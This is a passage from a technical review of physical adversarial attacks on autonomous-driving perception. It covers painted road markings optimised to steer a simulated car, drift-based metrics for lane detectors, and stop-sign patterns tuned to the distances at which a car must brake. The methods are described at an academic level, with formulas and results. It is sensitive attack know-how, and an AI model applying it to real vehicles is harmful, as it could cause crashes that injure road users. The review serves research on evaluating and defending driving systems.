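When every mask value is 0 or 1, exactly one rectangle is visible at each covered pixel. The printed formula is slightly wrong on edges, because each factor should contain the mask instead of the visibility. If the top rectangle half covers a pixel and two others cover it fully, the three visibilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to more than 1. The error can affect only edge pixels where at least three rectangles overlap.

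The program then needs to know where each canvas pixel appears in each frame and what colour it has there. A separate homography for every frame, G, maps image pixels to the canvas. A linear colour mapping, with a 3×3 matrix C and a vector b, converts the colour xₖ of a rectangle into its colour in the camera image. For image pixel n, with recorded colour Ĩ(n), the new colour is:

I(n) = (1 − Σₖ Vₖ(G(n))) · Ĩ(n) + Σₖ Vₖ(G(n)) · (C · xₖ + b)

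The paint replaces the road inside the rectangles, and all other pixels keep their recorded colour. Black paint (xₖ = 0) appears in the colour b, usually a dark grey because even black surfaces reflect some light.

This step, called compositing, avoids most of the distortions in the road patch method. Buildings, kerbs and parked cars look exactly as the camera recorded them, and no part of the picture is missing at the edges. But the formula would draw the marking over anything between it and the camera, such as a car ahead. The search used empty roads, so this problem did not arise.

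To find the homographies, Yang and colleagues repeated each drive 12 times with five coloured dots on the simulated road, which gave 60 matching points per frame. They fitted the colour mapping to 22 further runs, each with the whole canvas in a different colour. The formula allows a different colour mapping for each frame, but the experiments used the same one for all frames. Three recorded drives required 61 runs in total: 36 for the homographies, 22 for the colours and 3 for the clean frames.

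### Gradients for colour and shape

After those 61 runs, the search needs no simulator. The program draws the current rectangles into all the frames, runs the steering network and computes g(n), the gradient of the objective with respect to each image pixel. The gradient for the colour of rectangle k follows directly from the compositing formula:

∇xₖ = Σ_frames Cᵀ · Σₙ Vₖ(G(n)) · g(n)

Each image pixel counts once, so a distant view of a rectangle, which fills only a few pixels, does not get too much weight, unlike in the road patch method.

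Shape is harder because the masks are not generally differentiable with respect to a rectangle's width or angle. Yang and colleagues approximate the gradient by interpolation. They divide the range of each shape parameter θ into equal steps and draw the frame twice more, with θ at the nearest step below (θ⁻) and above (θ⁺). They treat the frames in between as a blend of these two pictures, I⁻ and I⁺, which gives:

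∇θ = Σ_frames Σₙ g(n) · (I⁺(n) − I⁻(n)) / (θ⁺ − θ⁻)

Suppose a rectangle is 20.3 pixels wide and the steps are one pixel apart. The pictures for widths of 20 and 21 differ only in a thin strip along one edge, and the sum estimates how the steering would respond if the paint covered that strip. Five rectangles have 20 shape parameters, so the program draws 40 extra pictures for every frame. None of them goes through the network, which saves computation.

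The search runs from four random starting patterns for 250 steps each. Together with the calibration it takes up to 2.5 hours per scenario.

### Why the recorded drives need disturbances

The network comes with CARLA. It learned by imitating human drivers and was deliberately trained to recover from drift. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) reports that the training data comprised about 14 hours of driving, with noise injected during collection. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017), which introduced this type of network, explains that the noise slowly pushes the car off its path while a person is driving, and that the network learns from the person's correction but not from the push. In that paper's experiments, only 12 minutes of a two-hour dataset contained such noise. Without those 12 minutes, the network completed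 56% of simulated trips instead of 88% in the town where it had trained, and 22% instead of 64% in a new town.

When the car is further right, the network normally steers left, and a marking has to overcome these corrections. They are missing from an undisturbed drive but present in a drive with disturbances to the right, which shows the road from further right.

Yang and colleagues compared three ways of using the disturbed drives:

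- **Random:** the disturbances in each drive go in both directions.
- **Pooled groups:** the drives come in pairs, one disturbed only to the left and the other only to the right, and a single search uses all of them.
- **Separate groups:** one search uses the undisturbed drive and those disturbed to the right, and looks for markings that steer the car right. A second search does the same for the left, and the program keeps the better result.

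The objective in the separate searches is the change in steering angle in the chosen direction, summed over all frames of all drives in the group. If a marking is meant to steer the car right, the car will hardly ever reach a viewpoint left of its normal path, so including that viewpoint forces the search to compromise for no benefit. The pooled objective also takes the absolute value of each drive's summed change, so as written it would reward a marking that steers right in one drive and left in another.

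The table gives averages over six kinds of pattern: the single black rectangle and one to five coloured rectangles. Deviation is the average distance between the car's paths with and without the markings. The infraction score adds 2 points for leaving the lane, 6 for hitting a vehicle or fixed object and 9 for hitting a pedestrian.

| Drives used in the search | Deviation | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|
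| 1, undisturbed | 1.06 | 4.14 |
| 3, random | 1.05 | 4.96 |
| 3, pooled groups | 1.15 | 5.12 |
| 3, separate groups | 1.12 | 5.61 |
| 5, separate groups | 1.14 | 5.40 |
| 7, separate groups | 1.18 | 5.67 |

The disturbed drives raised the infraction score by about a third but hardly changed the average deviation. This may be because these drives matter most when the car is about to recover and a little more drift can take it over the line or into an obstacle. Going from three drives to seven brought almost no further gain, and each additional drive requires 13 simulator runs.

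### Results in CARLA

The main comparison covered 40 scenarios. The car should drive straight in 16, bear left in 12 and bear right in 12. The network drove all of them without infractions when there were no markings. Yang and colleagues generated patterns with three drives in separate groups and, as the baseline, with 1,000 runs of Bayesian optimisation. They then placed the finished patterns on the simulated road, measured deviation without other cars or pedestrians, and averaged the infraction score over ten runs with cars and pedestrians placed at random.

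| Rectangles | Deviation, Bayesian | Deviation, gradient | Infractions, Bayesian | Infractions, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 3.85 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 4.30 | 5.20 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.13 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 4.53 | 6.04 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 3.79 | 6.35 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 1.33 | 4.73 | 6.65 |

These scores are better evidence than the road patch method's scores on recorded drives. CARLA rendered the markings itself and moved the car with its own physics, so any errors in compositing the markings would have tended to lower the scores.

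With one rectangle, the two methods performed similarly, and the gradient search matched or beat the deviation from the Bayesian optimisation baseline in only about half of the scenarios. The gradient search's advantage grew with the number of rectangles. Bayesian optimisation gained almost nothing from additional rectangles, even though five rectangles can reproduce any pattern that a single rectangle can make, so it failed to find better patterns that existed.

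The infraction score also varied with the type of road. With five rectangles, it was 4.86 on straight roads for the gradient search and 1.69 for the baseline. Right turns were the easiest to attack with either method (9.04 and 7.92). On left turns, the baseline scored at least as high as the gradient search with up to four rectangles, even though the gradient search moved the car further from its path.

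Other road users account for part of the infraction scores. On empty roads, the averages for five rectangles were 4.6 for the gradient search and 3.4 for the baseline. Yang and colleagues report no score for runs with traffic but without markings. The network sometimes hits other cars even without markings. In tests by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, this happened about once every 3.3 kilometres in familiar conditions, so such collisions probably add little to the scores on a short stretch of road.

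The searches used only clear weather at noon, and the patterns lost some of their effect in other conditions. With five rectangles, the gradient search's infraction score fell from 6.65 to 5.87 under cloud, 5.26 in rain and 4.37 at sunset. The baseline's score fell from 4.73 to 3.56, 3.81 and 2.67 in the same conditions.

### How strong the baseline was

The gradient search used a sixteenth of the simulator runs, and no choice of baseline settings would have removed that advantage. The difference in pattern strength is less certain, because Yang and colleagues may have given the baseline an unsuitable objective. They used the same objective for both methods and describe it as a sum of steering changes in which opposite changes cancel. Boloor and colleagues had found that a similar objective, the summed steering angle, worked badly. The cancelling does little harm on recorded drives, where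 the car cannot respond to the markings. In the closed-loop runs of the Bayesian search, however, the car steers back, and its corrections hide the drift that the search is meant to find.

Bayesian optimization itself has also improved. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, note that researchers widely believed it was limited to about 20 parameters, which patterns of three or more rectangles exceed. They trace many of the failures to how the software fits the statistical model, because the fit can get stuck at its initial settings when there are many parameters. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, found that the standard method works far better with a small change that makes the model expect the score to vary more slowly with each parameter when there are more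 of them. Neither study tested driving, but a version with this change might well have made use of the extra rectangles.

The gradient search also needed its disturbed drives to cause more infractions than the baseline. With only the undisturbed drive, its average score over the six kinds of pattern was 4.14, compared with 4.29 for the baseline, although it still moved the car further from its path.

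### Recorded viewpoints compared with calculated ones

Drawing markings into several trajectories requires at least three drives along the same stretch, two of them with deliberate steering errors, and an exact homography for every frame, whereas the road patch method needs one ordinary trace. If the homographies are inaccurate, the marking appears to slide along the road as the car approaches. A simulator can repeat a drive with dots on the road to provide matching points, but a real car cannot follow exactly the same path 12 times. For real recordings, Yang and colleagues suggest marking the matching points by hand, or calibrating the camera and measuring the car's motion accurately.

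Every frame is recorded from a real viewpoint, so it has none of the distortions of a redrawn frame. But the recorded drives cover only a few narrow strips of road. If the disturbed drive passes 30 centimetres right of the normal path and the marking has already pushed the car 80 centimetres to the right, the search has no frame from the car's position and cannot test whether the network will keep steering right or recover. Yang and colleagues call their disturbances small but give no size, so it is unclear how much of a typical departure the recordings covered.

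Without a motion model, the method also does not predict how far the car will go. The search produces only a total change in steering, so finding out whether the car would leave its lane takes a separate closed-loop test.

That total is an imperfect guide to drift because it counts all frames equally. In the bicycle model, a brief steering error moves the car sideways by a distance roughly proportional to the time left. Over one second at ten frames a second, an error in the first frame moves the car about 19 times as far as the same error in the last. A marking usually fills more of the picture in later frames, so the search may favour errors that come too late to move the car far.

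Boloor and colleagues point out that the network they attack computes its steering from only the current camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. Its steering at a given place does not depend on how the car got there, so the recordings only need to cover the right places. For OpenPilot 0.7.0, which also uses information from earlier frames, the recorded drives would also have to resemble the attacked car's recent path, and the search would need a surrogate objective.

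### Later work and real recordings

*Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) brought a prediction of the car's motion back into this approach. It replaced the interpolation for placing the pattern with a fully differentiable image-warping function. It also trained a network to predict the next picture from the current one and the car's action, using drives with random disturbances like those of Yang and colleagues. These changes made it possible to search for a pattern that leads the car to a chosen place within 25 time steps. However, the algorithm as printed still runs the simulation at every step to get the actual next picture. The method was tested only in CarRacing, a simple game seen from above, where the car reached the chosen place but did not always face the intended direction.

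Compositing may also get the colours wrong. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) argue in *UNDREAM* that patterns optimised on flat pictures often fail when placed in a simulator, because lighting and surface materials change their appearance. Their software renders the altered object in Unreal Engine, the game engine that CARLA also uses, and computes the gradients with a second, differentiable renderer. They tested it on image classification and object detection, but not on driving. Yang and colleagues' colour mapping corrects for the scene's overall brightness and tint, and their markings worked in the simulator. But a single mapping for all frames cannot represent a shadow across part of the road or glare that appears only from certain angles.

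On a real road, the camera's automatic exposure would also change the colours from frame to frame, so each frame might need its own mapping. Yang and colleagues did not test this, since all their recordings came from CARLA. They say they worked in simulation partly for safety, because the markings they found cannot be used directly to cause accidents.

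## Measuring lane detectors by simulated drift from the lane centre

Researchers can also use synthesised drives to compare lane detectors. Sato and Chen wanted to know whether the usual scores for lane detectors predict how well a car would drive. They connected four published detectors to OpenPilot's controller, let each one steer through the same recorded clips, and measured how far the car strayed from the lane centre. They redrew the frames as in the road patch method and kept the human driver's speed.

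### Accuracy and F1

The normal scores come from a 2017 competition, the TuSimple Lane Detection Challenge. Accuracy is the share of points on the true lane line for which the detected line is within 20 pixels in the same image row. The F1 score counts whole lines, and a detected line counts as correct if its accuracy is at least 85%. F1 combines precision P (the share of detected lines that are correct) with recall R (the share of true lines that the detector found):

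F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

Sato and Chen object that nobody has justified the 20 pixels or the 85%. With a focal length of 900 pixels, 20 pixels correspond to 22 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres but 1.33 metres at 60 metres. If a detector places both lane lines 30 centimetres too far out, every point closer than 13.5 metres counts as wrong, and those points fill most of the road's rows in the picture. Yet the midpoint between the lines, which the car follows, is still correct. The scores also give a line two lanes away the same weight as the lines of the car's own lane.

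### Two measures of drift

The end-to-end lateral deviation (E2E-LD) is the car's largest distance from the lane centre during a closed-loop drive:

E2E-LD = max | Lₜ − Cₜ |, over all frames t up to T_E

Lₜ is the car's sideways position in frame t, and Cₜ is the position of the lane centre at that point. Sato and Chen set T_E to 20 frames, or one second, because successful road patches take about that long to make a car leave its lane.

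E2E-LD is too slow to compute repeatedly while training a detector, so Sato and Chen added a cheaper substitute, the per-frame simulated lateral deviation (PSLD). The detector steers for a single frame. From then on the controller follows the true lane centre, so the calculation needs no further pictures:

PSLD = (1 / T_p) · max | L̃ₜ − Cₜ |, over frames t from 1 to T_p

L̃ₜ is the car's position in this simplified drive. The main results use a T_p of 10 frames, or half a second.

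If a RAV4 is travelling at 20 metres a second in the centre of a straight lane, and in every frame the detector detects the lane as bending so far left that the steering wheel turns at its full permitted rate, the front wheels turn by 0.0258 radians a second. After one second the car is 20² · 0.0258 / (6 · 2.65) = 0.65 metres from the centre, so E2E-LD is 0.65 metres.

PSLD depends on the frame it starts from. In frame 1, the wrong detection turns the steering wheel by 1.25°, and the controller then straightens it. Half a second later the car is about 4 millimetres from the centre, which gives a PSLD of 0.4 millimetres. By frame 15 of the same drive, the car is already 22 centimetres off centre and pointing 2.7° to the left, with the steering wheel at 17.5°. Even if the controller turns the wheel back as fast as it can from frame 16 on, the car ends up 1.00 metre from the centre, and PSLD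 is 0.10 metres. If the detector had detected the lane correctly in frame 15, the distance would have been 0.96 metres. The detection in frame 15, which PSLD is supposed to measure, accounts for only 4 centimetres of the distance, and the earlier frames account for the rest.

### Four detectors on 100 clips

The comparison needed recordings with lane line annotations and driving data, but Sato and Chen knew of no dataset that had both. They made one, Comma2k19-LD, by marking the left and right lines by hand in 2,000 frames from comma2k19. The frames form 100 one-second clips, chosen at random from drives faster than 30 mph (48 km/h).

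Each of the four detectors has a different design. SCNN classifies each pixel as part of a lane line or not. UltraFast selects the most likely position of each line in every image row. PolyLaneNet outputs the coefficients of a curve, and LaneATT starts from straight candidate lines and shifts their points sideways. All four had been trained on TuSimple images, so Sato and Chen cropped the new frames to resemble those images.

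Each combination of clip and detector had its own road patch. Half of the patches were meant to push the car left and half to push it right. The surrogate objective was the average sideways position of all detected lines, weighted by the detector's confidence in each.

| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | E2E-LD, no attack | Accuracy, attack | E2E-LD, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.93 | 0.21 m | 0.68 | 0.48 m |
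| UltraFast | 0.92 | 0.18 m | 0.60 | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.78 | 0.20 m | 0.59 | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 0.89 | 0.21 m | 0.51 | 0.72 m |

Without an attack, the detectors differed by 15 percentage points in accuracy but only 3 centimetres in drift. Under attack, SCNN had the highest accuracy, but PolyLaneNet drifted least. The other three came in the same order on both measures.

PolyLaneNet may lead because it suits highway driving, rather than because its design is more robust. In an earlier version of the study, *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2021) note that PolyLaneNet is biased towards straight lines, which helps on highways. All of comma2k19 comes from one 20-kilometre stretch of California's Highway 280, according to *A Commute in Data* (Schäfer, Santana and colleagues, 2018).

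The search may also have been worse at finding patches for PolyLaneNet. In the 2021 tests with PolyLaneNet steering, patches made for PolyLaneNet pushed the car out of its lane in 78% of cases, while patches made for LaneATT did so in 88%. For an attack that added plain lines to the road, the figures were 48% and 90%. The results from PolyLaneNet's own patches therefore understate how far an altered road could mislead it.

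PolyLaneNet's lead also disappeared when Sato and Chen trained all four detectors a little further, on 100 other comma2k19 clips. In the appendix reporting this test, PolyLaneNet's drift under attack rose from 0.38 to 0.54 metres, slightly above SCNN's 0.52. Sato and Chen still describe PolyLaneNet as the most robust there, which contradicts their table.

### The sign of the correlation

Sato and Chen also calculated, for each detector, how strongly accuracy and PSLD correlated with E2E-LD over the 100 clips:

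| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | PSLD, no attack | Accuracy, attack | PSLD, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | −0.65 | 0.93 | −0.13 | 0.96 |
| UltraFast | −0.58 | 0.54 | −0.24 | 0.93 |
| PolyLaneNet | −0.60 | 0.49 | −0.27 | 0.97 |
| LaneATT | −0.57 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

Without an attack, the correlations for F1 were also negative, between −0.55 and −0.60. Sato and Chen's main conclusion, based on these negative correlations, is that recent gains in accuracy and F1 may not have improved driving and may even have made it worse.

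But E2E-LD is a distance from the lane centre, so smaller is better. A negative correlation would ordinarily mean that the car drifted less in clips where the detector was more accurate, which is what a useful score should show. The conclusion follows only if Sato and Chen reversed the sign of the drift before calculating the correlations, so that larger values meant better driving. The paper, its appendix, the project page and the description of the released code mention no such reversal.

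Results in the appendix make a reversal unlikely. Sato and Chen also measured detection error as the average distance in metres between the detected and true lines. Without an attack, this distance correlated positively with E2E-LD for all four detectors, at 0.23 to 0.71. If no measure was reversed, this agrees with the accuracy result, since the car drifted more when distance errors were larger and when accuracy was lower. If Sato and Chen had reversed all the measures where smaller is better, the distance correlations would stay positive, but the accuracy result would mean that the car drifted more when the detector was more accurate. Both results could hold only if detections with more points inside the 20-pixel limit tended to be further from the true lines in metres, which is hard to believe.

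The results of the extra training support the same conclusion. The training raised PolyLaneNet's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.93 and LaneATT's from 0.89 to 0.93, and each model's drift without an attack fell by 7 centimetres. For SCNN and UltraFast, accuracy changed by at most 0.01 and drift by at most 1 centimetre.

The mistake may have happened because Sato and Chen thought of E2E-LD as a performance score but calculated with the distance itself. They write that UltraFast has the "highest E2E-LD" without an attack, although its drift of 0.18 metres is the lowest of the four.

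Read in the ordinary way, the results without an attack favour accuracy. The average strength of accuracy's correlation with drift, ignoring the sign, was 0.60, compared with 0.59 for PSLD. Accuracy was the better predictor for every detector except SCNN. Sato and Chen also searched for thresholds that would make F1 more useful, and their table gives 5 pixels and 90% as the best setting without an attack. At that setting, F1's correlations with drift ranged from −0.24 to 0.10, which makes it almost useless as a predictor if less drift is better.

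A correlation within one detector, whether positive or negative, does not show whether progress from one detector to the next helped or harmed driving. That would require comparing many detectors, and four are too few.

The results under attack are better supported. The correlations for accuracy were between −0.27 and 0.08, so accuracy barely predicts how far a patch will push the car. PolyLaneNet ranked third by accuracy, even though the car drifted least with it. A buyer who chooses a detector by its accuracy on attacked images could pick the wrong one, although the appendix shows that the right choice also depends on the training data.

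Differences in the car's speed between clips may explain part of accuracy's weakness under attack. With the steering at its limit from the start, a centred car drifts at most 0.29 metres in one second at 30 mph but 1.36 metres at 65 mph. The same detection error therefore produces very different drift in different clips. Accuracy does not depend on speed, while PSLD uses the same speed as E2E-LD. Comparing clips at similar speeds would show how much of the gap remains, but Sato and Chen do not report such a comparison.

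### Why PSLD agrees so well under attack

The correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 are weaker support for PSLD than they seem, because Sato and Chen did not calculate the two metrics independently. To get PSLD for frame 15 under attack, they simulated the attacked drive up to frame 14, then used the synthesised frame and the car's state at that point. As in the worked example, most of the result comes from the position, heading and steering that the car already had. Those values come from the same simulated drive that E2E-LD measures, so a high correlation is nearly guaranteed.

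This procedure also saves no time, because PSLD can't start until the full closed-loop drive is finished. Without an attack, PSLD starts from the recorded frames instead. The test is fairer in this case, and the correlations were 0.38 to 0.93.

The published PSLD values under attack do not fit the formula. SCNN's value of 0.58 metres, multiplied by 10 frames, would put the car 5.8 metres from the lane centre within half a second, so the published values probably leave out the division by T_p. A constant factor does not change a correlation, but the values are not comparable with results from the printed formula.

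Sato and Chen chose T_p by trying every length from 1 to 20 frames on the same 100 clips. The best average correlation was at 10 frames without an attack and 5 frames with one. The choice made little difference, since the ranking of the detectors was similar at every length.

They suggest adding PSLD to the training of lane detectors, with a differentiable controller in place of OpenPilot's, but did not try it. The steering limit could be an obstacle, because the gradient is zero whenever the controller's steering command exceeds the limit.

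### The reference is also an estimate

The study treats E2E-LD as the ground truth, but no car drove these paths. The values come from redrawn frames and the kinematic bicycle model, so the correlations compare one approximation with another. As with the road patch scores, the two can share an error and still agree.

The lane centre is also an estimate, since Sato and Chen did not survey the road. For PSLD, they had the motion model and OpenPilot's controller follow the human driver's recorded path, and took the smoother path this produced as the lane centre, partly because a human path does not match the motion model's behaviour. If the driver kept 20 centimetres to the left, this centre would shift by about the same amount, which is as large as the average drift without an attack. Sato and Chen acknowledge that finer comparisons between detectors would need a more accurate centre line.

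They also adjusted each clip's camera matrix by hand until the simulated car could drive in a straight lane. This removes obvious calibration errors, but it means they tuned the simulation by looking at its output.

In the 2021 study, Sato and Chen simulated 20 highway drives without an attack, for 2.5 seconds each, and compared the simulated car's path with the human driver's. The paths differed by more than 0.735 metres in 5% of the drives with PolyLaneNet and 30% with SCNN. Sato and Chen attribute the differences to inaccuracies in the motion model and unsteady human driving, among other causes. But they used the same motion model and drives for all four detectors, so the detectors must account for much of the difference between 5% and 30%.

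A direct check would compare simulated drift with the drift of a real car using the same detector. Suitable recordings of ordinary driving are becoming available. *OpenLKA* (2025) contains lane-centre deviations from recent production cars, and *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) treats deviations over 0.25 metres as anomalies. Both take the car's position from OpenPilot's vision model, so a check against them would still rely on a lane detector.

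### Later metrics

Drift in metres has not replaced the older scores. *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2024), a survey, lists Comma2k19-LD among the datasets but describes F1 as the primary metric. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still uses the 20-pixel and 85% thresholds to measure how shadows, reflections and similar effects mislead lane detectors. It tests the effect on driving separately, by running OpenPilot in CARLA. *AD²* (2026) measures the distance from the lane centre under attack, as E2E-LD does, but takes it directly from closed-loop runs in CARLA.

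*LDTR* (2024) keeps F1, but in datasets that count a line as correct when it overlaps enough with the true one, it lowers the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.2 because the stricter limit rejects many detections that are good enough to drive with. It also limits how far the detected line's shape may stray from the true one.

In *LSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024) propose a replacement for E2E-LD. They object that a distance in metres ignores the vehicle and the scene, since the same drift is more dangerous beside a cycle lane than beside an empty lane. Their Lane Safety Metric scores each detection from 0 to 1. It checks whether the detector detects the lane far enough ahead for the car to brake, and whether the detected lane centre is close enough to the true one. The tolerance is half the difference between the lane's width and the vehicle's. Sato and colleagues used the same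 rule to get their 0.735 metres for highways. If the detected centre is off by more than 80% of the tolerance over a long enough distance, the score depends on what is in the next lane and how fast a collision would be.

The safety score differs from F1 in some constructed examples. At 100 km/h, a system that detects only 30 metres of the left line has a precision of about 100% and a recall of about 75%, but a safety score of 0, because the car could not stop in time. If the system misplaces both lines but gets their midpoint nearly right, precision and recall are close to 0 and the safety score is 0.95.

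In most of their tests, however, Gamerdinger and colleagues found that F1 and safety scores rose and fell together. The correlation between the two, calculated from their published averages for ten simulated scenarios, is about 0.7 for both UltraFast and LaneATT. This fits the ordinary reading of Sato and Chen's negative correlations. The safety score includes no simulated steering, so this result is not independent evidence about driving. *EPSM* (2025) builds on the safety metric and judges a detected lane's sideways accuracy by its mean error.

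A metric designed around driving can predict driving performance less well than a standard accuracy score. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared object detectors' scores with closed-loop driving performance in CARLA. Average precision, the standard accuracy score, correlated highly with driving performance, while metrics that measure how detection errors change the planned path did significantly worse. The nuScenes Detection Score, a version of the standard score adapted to driving, was the best predictor.

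## From missed stop signs to missed stops

A stop sign detector affects what the camera sees next through braking rather than steering. When it detects a sign, the car slows down, which gives the camera more frames of the sign. Several research groups had designed printed patterns that hide a stop sign from a detector, but they measured success by the share of frames in which the detector missed it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether the patterns would make a car drive past the sign without stopping.

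*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) separates these two kinds of failure. A model-level failure is a wrong output from a network, while a system-level failure is behaviour of the whole vehicle that breaks its functional or safety requirements. A wrong output causes a system-level failure only if it carries through the later components. The researchers' search returned 9,748 papers, from which they selected 21 on attacks that reach the system level.

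### Tracking and braking distance

A stop sign detector's errors must get past two filters to cause a missed stop. The tracker, a program that links detections of the same object from frame to frame, starts a track only after H detections in a row and deletes it only after R misses in a row, so isolated errors have no effect. In Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, H is 4 and R is 6.

Some trackers keep undetected objects for much longer. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses H = 6 and R = 60 for a camera that records 30 frames a second, so to erase an object that the car is already tracking, an attack has to hide it for two seconds. If the attack hides the object in 98% of frames, and the frames are independent, the chance of 60 misses in a row is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%.

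The other filter is the braking distance, which for a speed v and a deceleration a is:

d = v² / (2a)

With hard braking at 6 m/s², this gives about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph. The car can stop normally if it has a track of the sign by this point, but not if the track starts later.

Take FTE, one of the attacks that Wang and colleagues tested, and the detector YOLO v3. The car approaches at 25 mph (11.2 metres a second) and its camera records 20 frames a second, so it travels 0.56 metres per frame. With the miss rates that they measured at each distance, the approach looks like this:

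| Distance to the sign | Frames | Share missed | Frames with a detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45–25 m | 36 | almost 100% | 0 |
| 25–20 m | 9 | 57% | 4 |
| 20–15 m | 9 | 13% | 8 |
| 15–10.4 m | 8 | 0% | 8 |

The detector misses the sign in 42 of 62 frames, or 68%. But it finds the sign in every frame within 15 metres, so a tracker with H = 4 has a track by the time the car is 12.8 metres from the sign. That leaves 2.4 metres before the car must brake, and it stops normally.

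### The stop-sign experiments

Wang and colleagues chose the most effective published attacks on four detectors. None came with source code, so the team rebuilt two, RP₂ and FTE, and used images from the original researchers for the third, SIB. Under the original test conditions, their copy of RP₂ hid the sign in 61.0% of frames, close to the published 63.5%. SIB hardly worked on their version of the Faster R-CNN detector, possibly because the original researchers had attacked a different version.

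They placed the printed signs beside a real road and filmed them with a phone along the direction of travel, from 45 metres away to 4 metres. They split this distance into nine ranges and ran the detectors on at least 400 frames from each to measure its detection rate. They then had a car approach a stop sign in the LGSVL simulator and randomly deleted detections to match the measured rates. The rest of the car's software was a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and OpenPilot's speed controller.

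The attacks hid the sign in up to 71.2% of frames, averaged over the nine ranges, but the car never passed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph. Each combination of speed and attack had ten runs.

The 71.2% figure overstates the attack's effect. It is the result for RP₂ on YOLO v2, an old detector that could not find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. By the same measure, the unaltered sign scores 66%. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. Part of the gap between missed frames and missed stops therefore comes from counting frames in which the detector would have missed the unaltered sign too.

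### Two causes and a redesign

Wang and colleagues trace the failures to how the earlier searches chose their views of the sign. These searches used EoT with sign sizes drawn uniformly from some range, but a moving car does not record all sizes equally often. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = f · L / D pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. At a steady speed v and η frames a second, the number of frames per pixel of width is:

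η · f · L / (v · s²)

Small, distant views are therefore more common than large ones. As the sign grows from 30 to 120 pixels, it is smaller than 60 pixels in two thirds of the frames. Sampling sizes uniformly from that range would produce views this small only a third of the time.

The earlier searches also ignored the braking distance. Detecting the sign within that distance is too late for the car to stop at it, and no pattern is needed at distances where the detector misses even a normal sign. A pattern that has to work at every distance may do worse at the distances that matter. In a simulated test of RP₂, patterns from a search over a narrow range of sizes hid the sign in 70.5% of frames on average, compared with 51.9% for a wide range.

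The redesigned attack, SysAdv, concentrates on the distances that affect the stop and weights them as a moving car would see them. The table gives the share of runs in which the car passed the stop line:

| Detector and speed | Original attack | Realistic weights only | Critical distances only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO v3, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
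| YOLO v3, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| YOLO v5, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5, 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The average with both changes is about 70%. Reaching 10% for YOLO v5 required an extra adjustment to the search; without it, the car always stopped. The table omits three combinations of detector and speed because Wang and colleagues counted only those in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign.

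The tracker and the braking distance explain some of these results without a simulator. At 30 mph, the car records about seven frames between 20 and 15 metres from the sign. The redesigned attack let YOLO v5 find the sign in 52.8% of frames in this range and in very few farther out. For a detection rate p, the chance of at least four detections in a row among seven independent frames is:

p⁴ · (1 + 3 · (1 − p)) = 0.19

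The car should therefore miss its stop in about 81% of runs, and in the simulation it missed 80%. But a similar estimate for a car with YOLO v2 predicts that it would miss its stop at an unaltered sign in about 40% of runs at 25 mph, whereas the simulated car always stopped. The simulated tracker or brakes must have made stopping easier than the formula assumes.

How often the original attacks fail also depends on the car's tracker and braking. Wang and colleagues repeated the YOLO v5 test at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking strengths. Averaged over these settings, the original attack succeeded in 18% of runs and the redesigned one in 98%. With Autoware's tracker (H = 3, R = 5) and gentle braking of 3.4 m/s², the original attack succeeded half the time. A car that brakes gently has to start braking farther from the sign, where the original attack works best.

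With an attack printed on a pedestrian's T-shirt, 47% of runs ended in a collision even without the redesign, and 82% did with it. Wang and colleagues don't report a collision rate for an ordinary shirt, so the detectors' limited range may explain some of these collisions.

### What the recordings supply

The only recorded data this method uses are the detection rates by distance. Until it brakes, the car follows nearly the same path down its lane at a steady speed, whether or not the detector has found the sign. Its camera therefore reaches the recorded viewpoints, and the method doesn't need redrawn frames. In a steering attack, however, small errors soon take the camera to viewpoints that the drive didn't record.

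Braking changes when the car reaches each viewpoint, but the viewpoints stay roughly the same. A slower car records more frames at each distance. Researchers can therefore test a different speed, tracker or braking strength without filming again, as long as the camera and detector stay the same. Speed also affects defences. *AdROD* (2026) tested a defence against the redesigned attack in CARLA and found that a fast car can record too few frames of the sign for the defence to start tracking it.

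The approximation has several weak points:

- **Errors in neighbouring frames are related.** The simulation deletes detections independently, but consecutive pictures look alike. In the YOLO v5 example, if the detector missed the sign in the farther half of the range and found it in the nearer half, the same average rate would give about four detections in a row, enough for a track.
- **Braking tilts the camera.** The phone videos contain no pitching, and a phone may also process its pictures differently from a car's camera.
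- **The car may not drive straight towards the stop line.** On a bend or during a lane change, it reaches viewpoints that the recording lacks, and a vehicle ahead may block the sign.
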